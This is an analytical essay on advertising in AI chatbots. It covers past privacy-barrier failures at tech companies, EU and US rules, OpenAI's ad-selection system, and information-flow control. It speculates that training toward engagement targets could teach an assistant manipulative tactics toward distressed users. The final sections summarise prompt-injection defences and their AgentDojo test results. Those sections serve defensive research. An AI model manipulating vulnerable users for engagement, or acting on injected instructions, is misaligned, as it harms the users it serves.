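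In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month's revenue, in a settlement announced by the FTC (2019). The case mainly concerned sharing users' data with apps that their friends had installed, in violation of a 2012 order. In a court filing, the Justice Department (2019) listed the use of phone numbers provided for security to target advertising as a separate count, so the $5 billion was not a penalty for that practice alone. The settlement banned the practice. The government also alleged that Facebook had punished app developers less severely for breaking its privacy rules if they brought in significant revenue.

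From 2014 to 2019, more than 140 million users gave Twitter a phone number or email address after it said this would help secure their accounts. In May 2022 the FTC announced a $150 million penalty, a little over a dollar per user, and an order that banned Twitter from profiting from the data. The Justice Department came close to enforcing purpose limitation when it alleged that Twitter had falsely claimed to comply with transatlantic privacy agreements, which forbade uses incompatible with what users had authorized.

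Twitter had disclosed the problem in 2019 and said that it had used the data "inadvertently", IOL reported. That may be true, and if so it is a warning to anyone designing a barrier, because an engineer can break the promise without knowing it exists if phone numbers collected for security are in the same database as those collected for marketing.

Both companies were already under FTC orders when this happened, Twitter since 2011 and Facebook since 2012. The orders required independent privacy assessments every two years, but these did not stop either practice. An outside enforcer seemed to help in the currency market, but bank regulators can inspect trading records, whereas a privacy assessor may see only what the company chooses to show. To fix this, Facebook's 2019 order required the assessor to gather facts and run tests, and not to rely mainly on what managers said.

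### Google joins browsing records to names

Google bought DoubleClick, an advertising network that recorded which web pages people visited, in 2007. Google also had names and email addresses from Gmail and its other services. For nearly a decade it kept the two sets of records separate by default, as its privacy policy promised. It deleted that promise in the summer of 2016, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Common Dreams (2016).

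Vijayan (2016), in *Google Now Combining Browsing Data With Personally Identifiable Info*, reported that Google switched on the combined tracking by default for new accounts and asked existing users to opt in. Google presented the change as an update for people who use several devices. It also told ProPublica that it was not using keywords from Gmail to target advertisements on the web, and ProPublica corrected its story.

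The Australian consumer regulator sued Google, arguing that the on-screen notice had misled people about what they were agreeing to. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the case in December 2022. Google had changed its policy publicly and asked existing users for permission, so a law against misleading people did little for anyone who had relied on the old promise. Google could therefore remove the barrier once it no longer wanted to keep it.

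### WhatsApp and the account match

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum told users that nothing would change for them. That August Facebook notified the European Commission, which reviews large mergers, of the deal and said it could not reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. Facebook repeated this in answer to a follow-up question. The Commission approved the purchase in October.

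In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. According to MediaLaws, the purposes included advertising and marketing. Existing users had a limited time to opt out of having their data used for advertising.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports that investigators found automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. Facebook admitted the infringement, which reduced its fine, but said its errors were unintentional. The Commission concluded that the company had been at least negligent.

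Facebook made the WhatsApp change openly, as Google did with its own, but the earlier assurance had been wrong from the start. The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price and was for misinforming the Commission, not for joining the data. The merger approval stood because the Commission had concluded in 2014 that the deal would not harm competition even if matching were possible.

In all of these cases, the company already held both sets of data and a phone number or account that could connect them, so joining the data took little more than a software change. A chatbot provider that uses the same user account for its assistant and its advertising is in the same position.

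### Search and advertising at Google

Google was known for keeping its search engine independent of its advertising business. The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report, calls the arrangement a firewall. But Ben Gomes, the head of search until 2020, testified in the US government's monopoly case against Google that the company did not generally try to keep the two sides separate, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). He explained that Google followed a narrower rule, that no amount of spending on advertisements could improve a site's ranking in the search results. OpenAI's promise of answer independence is similar.

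Emails from early 2019 show how much pressure was possible within that promise. In *Getting ridiculous* (2023), a thread between Gomes, Fox and Thakur, three leaders of the search team discussed requests from the finance and advertising departments. Nick Fox compared Google to a factory:

revenue = price × quantity.

Google's advertising team worked on how much the company earned from each search, and it felt that the search team was doing too little about the number of searches. One proposed company goal was to increase commercial searches by 2% that year.

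Shashi Thakur objected that a better search engine can reduce the number of searches, because people find what they want sooner. He compared search to a shopping mall that makes each visit efficient so customers come back, even if they look at fewer products each time. He also wrote that Google's founders had separated search from advertising for a good reason.

On February 5, Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was falling behind its target. In an email included in Fisher and Dischler's *search revenue code yellow*, he asked the search team and the Chrome browser team to find out why searches were growing too slowly. He also asked recipients to keep the message private, since Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue. The next morning, Gomes wrote that search was "getting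 too close to the money".

The emergency ended after seven weeks, but Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, told Gomes that the year's plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". Gomes wrote in a draft reply, which he never sent, that his team could easily increase searches by making the product worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction. He also thought that using the number of searches to decide which changes to launch would have a "subtly bad effect" even if everyone refused to do obviously bad things.

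Something similar happened in Chrome that spring. Seven months earlier, the browser team had changed the address bar in a way that reduced the number of searches. In *Important SQV Update*, an exchange led by Dischler (2023), Chrome's head, Anil Sabharwal, resisted undoing the change because everyone agreed that this would be worse for users, and he offered other changes that would increase searches. Dischler asked him to reconsider, pointing out that the sales staff were about to miss their quota for a second quarter and that the share price might fall. The emails don't show who won. But Sabharwal had already conceded that, in hindsight, his team probably wouldn't have launched the change until it had others to make up for the lost searches. Revenue concerns would then have delayed a change that was good for users.

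Google disputed the government's reading of these emails and said that neither its advertising systems nor the ads shown affected ordinary search results. Gomes testified that he had written in frustration at six in the morning, that the argument was about how to measure growth, and that both teams wanted users to stay for the long term. He and Raghavan later agreed on a different measure that counts groups of related searches. A search for "costume" followed by one for "Halloween costume" counts once, so the team gains nothing by making people search twice.

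The government chose these emails to help win its case, and they don't establish that search results got worse. They show that revenue targets influenced decisions about the product while Google kept its promise about ranking. Google faced no penalty for this. In August 2024, the court ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and Google said it would appeal (Fortune, 2024).

Purpose limitation would not have helped, because the pressure didn't depend on moving anyone's personal data. A chatbot provider could likewise keep every promise about data and advertisers while giving the team that trains its assistant a target for conversations per user. Gomes could say that he would never turn off spelling correction, but reinforcement learning toward such a target could teach the assistant tactics that a person would refuse to use.

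### European rules on inferences about users

European law now does more than hold companies to their own promises. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to *gatekeepers*, large platforms that the Commission has designated, including Google's and Meta's. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent before combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services. A change like Google's in 2016 or WhatsApp's would now need that consent, whatever the privacy policy allowed.

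Consent can offer little protection if users have to pay to refuse. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between letting it combine their data for personalized advertising and paying for a subscription. Meta called the decision an attempt to handicap American companies and appealed. OpenAI was not among the first gatekeepers, which the Commission designated in September 2023.

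The GDPR gives extra protection to a fixed list of sensitive data, including health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the protection extends to facts that someone could infer. In *OT* (2022), a case about Lithuanian declarations of interests, the court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company did not mean to collect it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even when the medicine needed no prescription and the buyer might have wanted it for someone else.

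On this reasoning, a chatbot's inference that a user is depressed is very likely health data, even if the user never says the word. An inference that they can't pay their card bill is not on the list. An inference of ordinary anxiety about a Friday payment is somewhere in between.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has the same gap. Article 26(3) forbids online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, even if the user consents. A platform could still target people based on an inference that they are in debt, but not one that they are depressed. The ban also may not cover chatbots, because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, a definition that fits private conversations poorly.

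The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the example of the anxious borrower. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets people in dire financial circumstances with advertisements for predatory financial products.

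The article covers systems that have this effect as well as those built for it, so it could apply to a model that learned the behaviour in training. It applies whether the exploitation happens in an advertisement or in the assistant's reply. But a regulator would have to connect the behaviour to a listed vulnerability and to significant harm, so the article probably doesn't prohibit pushing a slightly overpriced product on someone who is merely having a bad night.

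### Proposals and American law

The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, could cover some of those milder cases. In its October 2024 review of existing consumer law, the Commission raised concerns about advertising that exploits people's personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so the act places no obligations on providers yet.

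Congress does not appear to have passed any law on advertising in chatbots. The GUARD Act, one of the more prominent chatbot bills, was introduced in the Senate in October 2025 and is meant to keep AI companions away from children. The FTC can still act if a provider deceives users about how it uses their conversations, but a provider that clearly discloses the practice faces much less risk from a deception claim.

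Utah has gone further for chatbots that offer something like therapy. Its House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, bars providers from using what a user types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, except when advertising the chatbot itself. The law also requires the chatbot to label any advertisement within a conversation and disclose the sponsor. These rules apply whether or not the user's words reveal a listed condition, so the law avoids the European problem of deciding which inferences are sensitive. But it probably would not protect someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about loans.

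## Advertising systems run separately from the chatbot

In the United States, then, the person asking a general-purpose assistant about loans at one in the morning depends mostly on how the provider chose to build its advertising system. OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a commitment it calls *answer independence*. To keep that promise, it runs one system that writes the answer and another that picks the advertisement. In October 2026, it described how the system that picks advertisements works.

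### From conversation to advertisement

Suppose the borrower lives in Ohio and uses ChatGPT's Free plan. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that put texts with similar meanings close together. According to EconoTimes, it then searches an index of advertisements for close matches. A credit union's advertisement can appear even if neither the borrower nor ChatGPT mentioned credit unions.

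Next, a language model that OpenAI has trained to select candidate ads reads the chat. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes an "orchestrator" that interprets what the user wants over several turns. At this step, the system can infer from separate remarks about card balances, a Friday payment and available loans that the user needs cash fast.

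The candidates then go through checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates. An auction, not the language model, determines which advertisement wins and its price. A final check can still suppress the winner if it is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise it appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. An auditor should ask what input that model receives, because a neutral-sounding introduction could still be tailored to the user's mood.

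OpenAI tells advertisers, in *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, that it runs a relevance-weighted, second-price auction and selects advertisements on "expected relevance and outcomes". In the textbook version of such an auction, the platform multiplies each advertiser's bid per click, *b*, by the estimated chance that this user will click, *p*. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up:

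price per click = (b₂ × p₂) / p₁,

where 1 marks the winner and 2 the runner-up. The bids below fall in the $3 to $5 range that OpenAI suggests as a starting point. The click rates are invented.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Calm user: chance of a click | Score | Anxious user: chance of a click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting app | $3 | 4% | 12¢ | 4% | 12¢ |
| Lender A | $5 | 2% | 10¢ | 6% | 30¢ |
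| Lender B | $4 | 2% | 8¢ | 6% | 24¢ |

With a calm user, the budgeting app wins at $2.50 per click, and the platform earns an average of 10 cents each time it shows the advertisement. With an anxious user, Lender A wins at $4 per click, and the platform earns an average of 24 cents. Without Lender B, the platform would earn only 12 cents, so most of the gain comes from lenders competing for the same anxious user.

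This auction depends on estimating who will click, and knowing that someone is anxious improves the estimate, even though no part of the auction is designed to detect anxiety. OpenAI's weights may well differ from the textbook's, since the company says it aims to maximize value for users as well as advertisers. But any platform that charges per click has a reason to predict clicks.

### A barrier that works in one direction

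OpenAI built the separation to keep advertisements out of answers, and the design looks strong for that purpose. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a question-and-answer page for users, advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. By default, the chat model has no access to the advertisement under its own reply, which makes this an access bar. A user can lift the bar by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" on an advertisement, which brings the advertisement into the conversation. Keeping the two systems apart also serves OpenAI's own interests, because a slow or broken advertising system then doesn't delay replies.

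The separation does not apply in the other direction, because the advertising system has to read the conversation to match ads to it. If the user has left personalization on, OpenAI's list of what it may use includes the current chat "including personalized model responses", which means ChatGPT's replies as well as the user's messages. Suppose the chat model remembers that the borrower lost a job in August and advises against any loan with fixed monthly payments while they are out of work. The advice is good, but it also puts a fact that the borrower had left out of the question where the advertising system can read it.

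Advertisers highly value information from chatbot conversations. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that a chatbot can infer commercial intent in more depth than a search engine can, because people write long prompts and refine what they want over many turns.

Answer independence also covers only advertisements, so a revenue target could still lead OpenAI to design the chatbot to keep people talking, much as Google's targets put pressure on its search team. OpenAI separately promises that it does not optimize for time spent, but an outsider would find that promise much harder to check than whether two pieces of software are connected.

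### What the advertising system may use, by country

Accounts of ChatGPT's targeting disagree partly because the rules vary by country and have kept changing.

| Where and from when | Current conversation | Past chats and memory |
|---|---|---|
| United States, February 2026 | Used | Used unless the user turns this off |
| United Kingdom, August 2026 | Used | Used only if the user consents |
| European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, late August 2026 | Used | Not used as of October 2026 |

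When OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9, it said it would match them to the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with advertisements. Personalization was on by default, according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026). Digiday reported that the policy for the British launch was to base advertisements on past chats, memory, advertising history and data from advertisers for people who consent, and on limited information such as the current conversation for everyone else.

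Several European outlets reported that OpenAI would ask users for consent before launching ads in Europe. Notebookcheck pointed out that there was nothing to consent to, because OpenAI had not introduced personalized ads in the EEA or Switzerland. But OpenAI says they are not "initially" available there, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* notes that OpenAI's email to users promised an opt-in prompt. The European restriction may therefore be temporary.

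None of these settings would help the borrower much. Users who decline personalization still get advertisements based on the current topic, their general location and their device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Turning personalization off protects the borrower's history, but the card balances, the Friday deadline and the worried phrasing are all in the current conversation. A Temporary Chat would help more, since OpenAI shows no advertisements there.

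Advertisers can also target ads using customer lists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) mentions "custom audiences" among the platform's new features. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You*, Cox (2026) reports what he found after his publication, 404 Media, bought two ads in ChatGPT: these let advertisers upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. Facebook and Twitter used the same technique.

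OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours and that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target a list. Advertisers can use a shorter list only to exclude people. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), citing OpenAI's reply, reports that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. The 25,000-user minimum stops a stalker from targeting one person, but it would not stop a large payday lender from uploading its former customers, who are a fairly good proxy for people short of money.

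OpenAI's page for users lists advertisers' "targeting selections" among the signals used for ads, and customer lists fit that description. The page also states that ads use information that "stays within ChatGPT", which seems to exclude such lists. In the EEA and Switzerland, ads are not personalized, which should rule out targeting by customer list, but OpenAI promoted that feature when it announced the European launch.

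### Withholding advertisements from vulnerable people

OpenAI has loosened its rules about where advertisements may appear. The original ban covered "sensitive or regulated topics", including health. By October, OpenAI's page for users mentioned only "sensitive topics", and "health" had become "personal health". Some health and financial companies can now advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August.

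The day after the launch, Battelle (2026) already expected something like this. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, he suggested that OpenAI's pledges left a large loophole, because the company had also said it would add new formats, objectives and ways for businesses to interact with people.

Neither version of the rule includes debt, so whether the borrower sees a lender's advertisement may depend on the guardrail for emotionally vulnerable conversations, which requires inferring who is vulnerable. OpenAI already makes a similar inference about age. It withholds advertisements from accounts it predicts belong to minors, using signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are usually active. Someone trying to find people who lose sleep worrying about money would start with much the same signals.

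So the company has a good reason to build exactly the inference that a predatory lender would pay for, and the only safeguard is a rule restricting how it can be used.

Wrongly blocked advertisements create commercial pressure to loosen the bar on advertising to vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of a million conversations involve a vulnerable user, and the filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It correctly blocks advertisements in 18,000 conversations and misses 2,000, but it also blocks them in 49,000 conversations where they would have done no harm. Nearly three-quarters of the lost advertising is therefore blocked by mistake, and a manager with a revenue target will want a less sensitive filter.

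The 2,000 missed conversations may be the most profitable. If anxious borrowers click on ads more often, the advertising system will learn to favor what those conversations have in common, which is distress that the filter didn't detect.

The order of the steps matters too. In EconoTimes' account, the check that suppresses inappropriate advertisements comes at the end, after a language model has read the conversation for commercial intent. OpenAI could instead run a vulnerability filter first, so that the rest of the advertising system receives nothing from the conversations it flags. The filter would still identify vulnerable users, so it should return only a yes or no, keep no list of the people it flagged, and have no connection to the software that estimates clicks.

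### Purchases and Sponsored Agents

At first, advertisers paid for views. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (May 2026) announced payment per click and promoted two tools for reporting what people do afterwards. One is a pixel, a piece of OpenAI code that runs on the advertiser's website. The other, the Conversions API, lets the advertiser send the same kind of information directly. Advertisers can now also ask the system to optimize for purchases or other outcomes.

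OpenAI says that advertisers receive only aggregate results. OpenAI itself receives more detailed information. If the borrower takes out the loan, the lender's website can report it to OpenAI, which says that such signals help it match advertisements better. The advertising system can then learn which kinds of conversation end in a loan without anyone labelling them as distressed. This is the training route again, except that it trains the system that picks advertisements.

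Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, examined the pixel on a phone. ChatGPT creates an identifier and links it to the user's account. When the user later visits an advertiser's site, the pixel sends OpenAI that identifier and details of the page, such as products searched for or articles read. Buchodi had observed 936 advertisers' pixels across 1,029 hostnames. The test shows that OpenAI can connect this browsing to an account, but not that it uses the browsing to choose advertisements. The identifier was also sent with a record of the user's consent to analytics, so the result may depend on privacy settings.

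According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, one measurement company found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer it gained through ChatGPT than through its usual search advertising. Ads are not allowed near personal health conversations, but WeightWatchers sells weight loss, and many people who ask a chatbot for low-calorie dinners are worried about their bodies. A filter has to distinguish the conversations about health from those that are only about dinner.

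With Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, users bypass the separation between the chatbot and advertisers by chatting directly with a business's own agent. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes agents that answer questions, recommend products and collect the contact details of likely customers.

OpenAI says that an advertiser sees only the messages the user sends it directly. By that account, a lender cannot read the borrower's earlier conversation with ChatGPT, but it can guess some of it from which advertisement brought the borrower, and the borrower may well repeat the rest. Answer independence does not apply to the lender's agent, whose job is to sell. The agent could have instructions to persuade, as the most effective chatbot in the e-book experiment did. The borrower would start talking to it minutes after getting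 impartial advice from ChatGPT, in what may look like the same place.

### Audits of delivered advertisements

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's code, but they can record which advertisements appear. SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found advertisements on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode, according to *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026). Rates vary a lot by subject. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) uses data from American desktop users and reports that advertisements were also becoming more common in their conversations about retail.

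MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported advertisements unrelated to the subject under discussion. The system may have matched them poorly, or it may have matched them to something the user said in an earlier conversation. A record of topics alone can't show which happened.

These counts show which subjects attract advertisements, but not which people see them. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans. This matters because a system that optimizes for clicks can deliver an advertisement unevenly between groups even when the advertiser hasn't asked it to. To find out whether the system responds to a user's emotional state, an auditor would also have to send the same request for a loan in a calm version and a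 frightened one.

Separating the advertising system from the chat model also does not affect other companies' code on the chatbot's web pages. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) covers a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA, which found that six of the nine chatbots it examined shared this information. After users rejected cookies, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. Chatbots commonly write the chat titles themselves to summarize the conversation, so a title such as "Urgent loan before Friday" would reveal the model's inference about the user to a tracker.

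### What other providers do

Meta separates advertising from its chatbot less strictly. Since December 16, 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, though it initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It says it does not show advertisements based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. This list closely resembles the GDPR's sensitive categories and, like them, omits money troubles. A loan advertisement could therefore reach the borrower on Instagram days later, when they would have little reason to connect it with the conversation.

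In January 2026, Google's Gemini app carried no advertisements, but the AI Overviews at the top of its search results did, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Qiu and Mei write that Google's existing search auction chooses the advertisements, which appear above and below the overviews and, in some markets, inside them. They classify Microsoft's advertisements in Copilot, like OpenAI's, as separate from the response.

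Anthropic carries no advertising in Claude and promoted this in a campaign around the 2026 Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." A provider with no advertising system can't feed chatbot data into one, which is a more complete separation than any barrier could provide. It also doesn't need to filter out ads at vulnerable moments and has no ad clicks to learn from.

### Advertisements inside the answer

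Researchers have also designed systems that put advertisements into the answer itself. Mitra divides the proposals by whether the auction happens before or after the model writes. In a design by Hajiaghayi and colleagues from 2024, advertisers compete before each segment of the answer, such as a sentence or paragraph. An advertiser's chance of winning a segment is

P(i) = bᵢqᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼqⱼ,

where *b* is the bid, *q* is the advertisement's relevance to the text, and the sum runs over all the advertisers. The model then works the winning advertisement into the segment. If a lender bids $5 with a relevance of 0.5 and a credit union bids $2 with a relevance of 0.75, the lender wins 62.5% of the time.

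Under this design, the credit union still gets a share of the segments, and an advertisement that fits the text may annoy people less than a banner. But the model that answers the user also writes the pitch, with access to both who is paying and how worried the user sounds, so there is no barrier left to audit. Judging by the e-book experiment, labels might not help much. *Position auctions*, which Mitra attributes to Balseiro and colleagues (2025), stay closer to the slots of traditional search advertising. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) is part of the research on software that detects advertisements woven into generated answers.

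Advertisements could reach an answer even if the provider never adopts such a design. Assistants increasingly call outside tools for prices, maps or bookings, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures tool servers that deliver advertisements to AI agents along with their other output. If ChatGPT called one of these servers, the chat model would read sponsored text that had not passed through OpenAI's advertising system. OpenAI could still truthfully say that its own advertisements had not influenced the answer.

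### Paying for free access

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it pays for access for people who don't subscribe. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a reported 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers among 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4%. Someone who can't cover a card payment is unlikely to buy a subscription, but would still benefit from a chatbot that explains debt options at one in the morning. In Ji and colleagues' model, advertising also extended useful service to people whom subscriptions alone left out.

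OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small, so the defence of advertising is mostly about what it may pay for later. Revenue of $1 billion a year, spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, comes to about 83 cents each. OpenAI earns more than that from each person who sees advertisements, since many users pay for ad-free plans or live where advertising has only just begun. By comparison, a subscriber to Go, the cheapest paid plan, brings in $96 a year before any advertising.

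It is also a defence of advertising in general and doesn't justify every use of a conversation. OpenAI launched in 31 European countries without using past chats or memory, so it evidently thinks advertisements based on the current conversation alone are worth selling. To defend the more intrusive American version, the company would have to show how much extra free service the additional data pays for.

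Free users can refuse advertisements, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. When they reach the message limit, ChatGPT may show a banner that offers to turn advertisements back on. The borrower could see that offer while working out how to pay the rent, which is a bad time to make a decision about privacy. Go subscribers can't refuse advertisements on their plan. To avoid them, they would have to move to a more expensive plan or return to the free one and refuse them there.

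A company that sells subscriptions instead of advertising still has a commercial objective, because it needs people to renew. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort every night is likely to renew, so training or release decisions aimed at renewals can favor soothing that person over helping them.

Subscriptions give a company less reason than advertising does to exploit a user's bad night. A flat fee brings in the same amount whether or not that night's conversation ends in a loan, and every extra message uses more of the provider's computing power. A provider that charges advertisers for views or clicks can earn more from each further reply. But subscriptions still reward a company for having a user who can't do without the product.

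## Rules on which user data may flow to commercial systems

Whether an AI provider makes money from advertising or subscriptions, the same company stores users' conversations and runs the software that sells ads or subscriptions. A written policy can limit what data that software reads, but engineers may easily break it, as Twitter's case suggests. Twitter used phone numbers that people had provided for security to sell advertising, which the company called inadvertent. With *information-flow control*, the computer enforces the policy. The system labels every piece of data, applies the same label to anything it computes from that data, and blocks any step that would send either somewhere the policy doesn't allow for that label. Computer scientists have worked on this since at least the 1970s, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes how recent defences apply it to AI agents.

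### Labels and noninterference

A label can list who may read a piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels and combines two of them by keeping only the readers that both allow. Suppose the borrower's loan request carries the label {assistant, advertising}, while the fact that they lost a job in August carries {assistant}. A summary that draws on both gets the label {assistant}, so the checker blocks it from reaching the advertising system, even if the summary doesn't mention the job.

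The strongest guarantee is *noninterference*, which means that changing a secret input never changes what the other side of the barrier can observe. Write *p* for the permitted input, *s* for the secret one, and *D(p, s)* for the probabilities of everything the other side might see, such as each possible advertisement. Noninterference requires that

D(p, s) = D(p, s′) for every p, s and s′.

The definition uses probabilities because language models give varying answers to the same input. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker property for every program in a small language they designed for AI agents. Their version lets a secret affect whether a program finishes, and they prove a limit on how much this can reveal. If the program always finishes for calm users but fails to finish 2% of the time for anxious ones, the two sets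 of probabilities can differ by at most 1 percentage point.

Withholding advertisements from distressed users violates noninterference, because an advertisement disappears when a user goes from calm to distressed. A provider that wants to protect users this way has to allow an exception to noninterference and keep it small.

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive for agents, since it would in effect stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Their system aims for *explicit secrecy*, which stops the agent from copying a secret into an outgoing message but lets the secret influence which actions it takes. This compromise may be sensible for an office assistant, but it is a poor one for advertising, where the choice of advertisement causes the harm even if the system sends no text about the user.

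### The bank barrier as an access rule

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the bank barrier into rules a computer can apply. It groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same *conflict-of-interest class*. An analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a company whose files they have already read, or to a class from which they have read nothing. In the usual military security model, access depends on the file's classification and the reader's clearance, regardless of what the reader has seen before.

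Their example has one bank and two competing oil companies. A new analyst has read nothing and makes these requests in order:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Oil Company-A's file | Allowed | The analyst has read nothing yet |
| Read Bank-A's file | Allowed | Banks and oil companies are in different classes |
| Read Oil Company-B's file | Refused | The analyst has read its competitor's file |
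| Write in Bank-A's file | Refused | The analyst could copy in Oil Company-A's secrets |

The last refusal is needed because a second analyst, who works for Oil Company-B, may also read Bank-A's file. The rule is severe because, taken literally, it stops an analyst who has read two companies' files from writing in either.

A chatbot provider could put what the assistant knows about a user's troubles and what sponsors are offering in one conflict class. A fresh copy of the model could open either file, but would then be barred from the other. For example, a copy that had read about a user's lost job could not see lenders' offers, so another copy would have to handle those. Brewer and Nash proved that a class of five competitors needs at least five analysts to cover every file. A provider could meet such a requirement by running more copies of the model, which would add computing costs but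 not the salaries a bank would have to pay.

As an exception, Brewer and Nash's model lets information flow anywhere once it has been *sanitised*, meaning disguised so that nobody can tell which company it describes. Brewer and Nash assumed that such disguise is possible and left to others the problem of people working out the company's identity from the disguised information. For a chatbot, that kind of inference is most of the difficulty, because many harmless-looking details are proxies for the user's state.

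### Labels on agents that read text

Most of the recent work on labels for language models is about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. The defence labels such text as untrusted and stops the agent from taking any consequential action based on it. Keeping a user's secrets from advertisers uses the same mechanism, with labels that mean "confidential" instead of "untrusted".

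An analyst can read an ordinary program's code to trace which inputs a result depends on. A language model's code doesn't show how the model turns a particular prompt into a reply, so any part of the prompt might have shaped any part of the reply. Costa and colleagues therefore give the reply the combined labels of everything the model read. If the lost job appears anywhere in the conversation, a soup recipe the model writes next is also labeled confidential.

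Their system, Microsoft's FIDES, avoids some of this by hiding labelled text from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a placeholder, such as the name of a variable that holds an email. A second model with no tools reads the email itself, and the system can restrict its reply to a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, goes further by having its planner write a whole program before receiving any untrusted data. The planner therefore needs each tool's output format in advance, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains.

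Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks such as paying bills and sending messages. The ordinary agent, running on GPT-4o, fell for 152 attacks. With policy checks on, none got through. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
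| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text recovers a good part of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

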